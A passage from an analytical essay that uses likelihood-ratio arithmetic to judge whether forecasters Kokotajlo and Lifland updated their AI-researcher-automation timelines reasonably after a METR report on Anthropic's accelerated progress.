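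Tadepalli's alternative explanation is that Anthropic sharply increased the computing power it uses for experiments, a possibility METR did not rule out. If that computing power grew twice as fast as usual, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast under Greenblatt's model. For progress to be twice as fast, other causes would have to contribute a further factor of about 1.6. The added computing power could therefore explain a substantial part of the speed-up, but on these numbers it would not explain most of it.

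The dates alone can't show who overreacted, because the test of belief movement needs probabilities for a fixed deadline. But a hypothetical example shows how strong METR's evidence would have to be to justify a large revision. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an AC by June 2027. Suppose he also gave about a 10% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027. To raise that to just over 50%, he would need evidence at least nine times as likely if a SAR arrives by then as if it doesn't. If METR's findings had a 60% chance of occurring in the first case, they could have at most about a 7% chance in the second.

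That seems too low. Hiring, more computing power for experiments or a late catch-up on reinforcement learning could each have produced a similar report without a SAR being close. If the chance of such a report in the second world was 20%, Lifland's probability should have risen only to 25%. Kokotajlo had started much higher. If his August forecast implied a 30% chance by the end of 2027, the same evidence would raise it to 56%, just enough to justify "probably in 2027".

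METR's report was the largest influence on the new forecasts but not the only one, so Lifland may have had other good reasons to move his forecast earlier. Still, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AC medians were more than two years apart in August, and by November both thought the SAR would probably arrive in 2027. On this evidence, Kokotajlo's revision looks reasonable, and Lifland's looks like an overreaction unless the redacted or unpublished evidence is much stronger than the public evidence.
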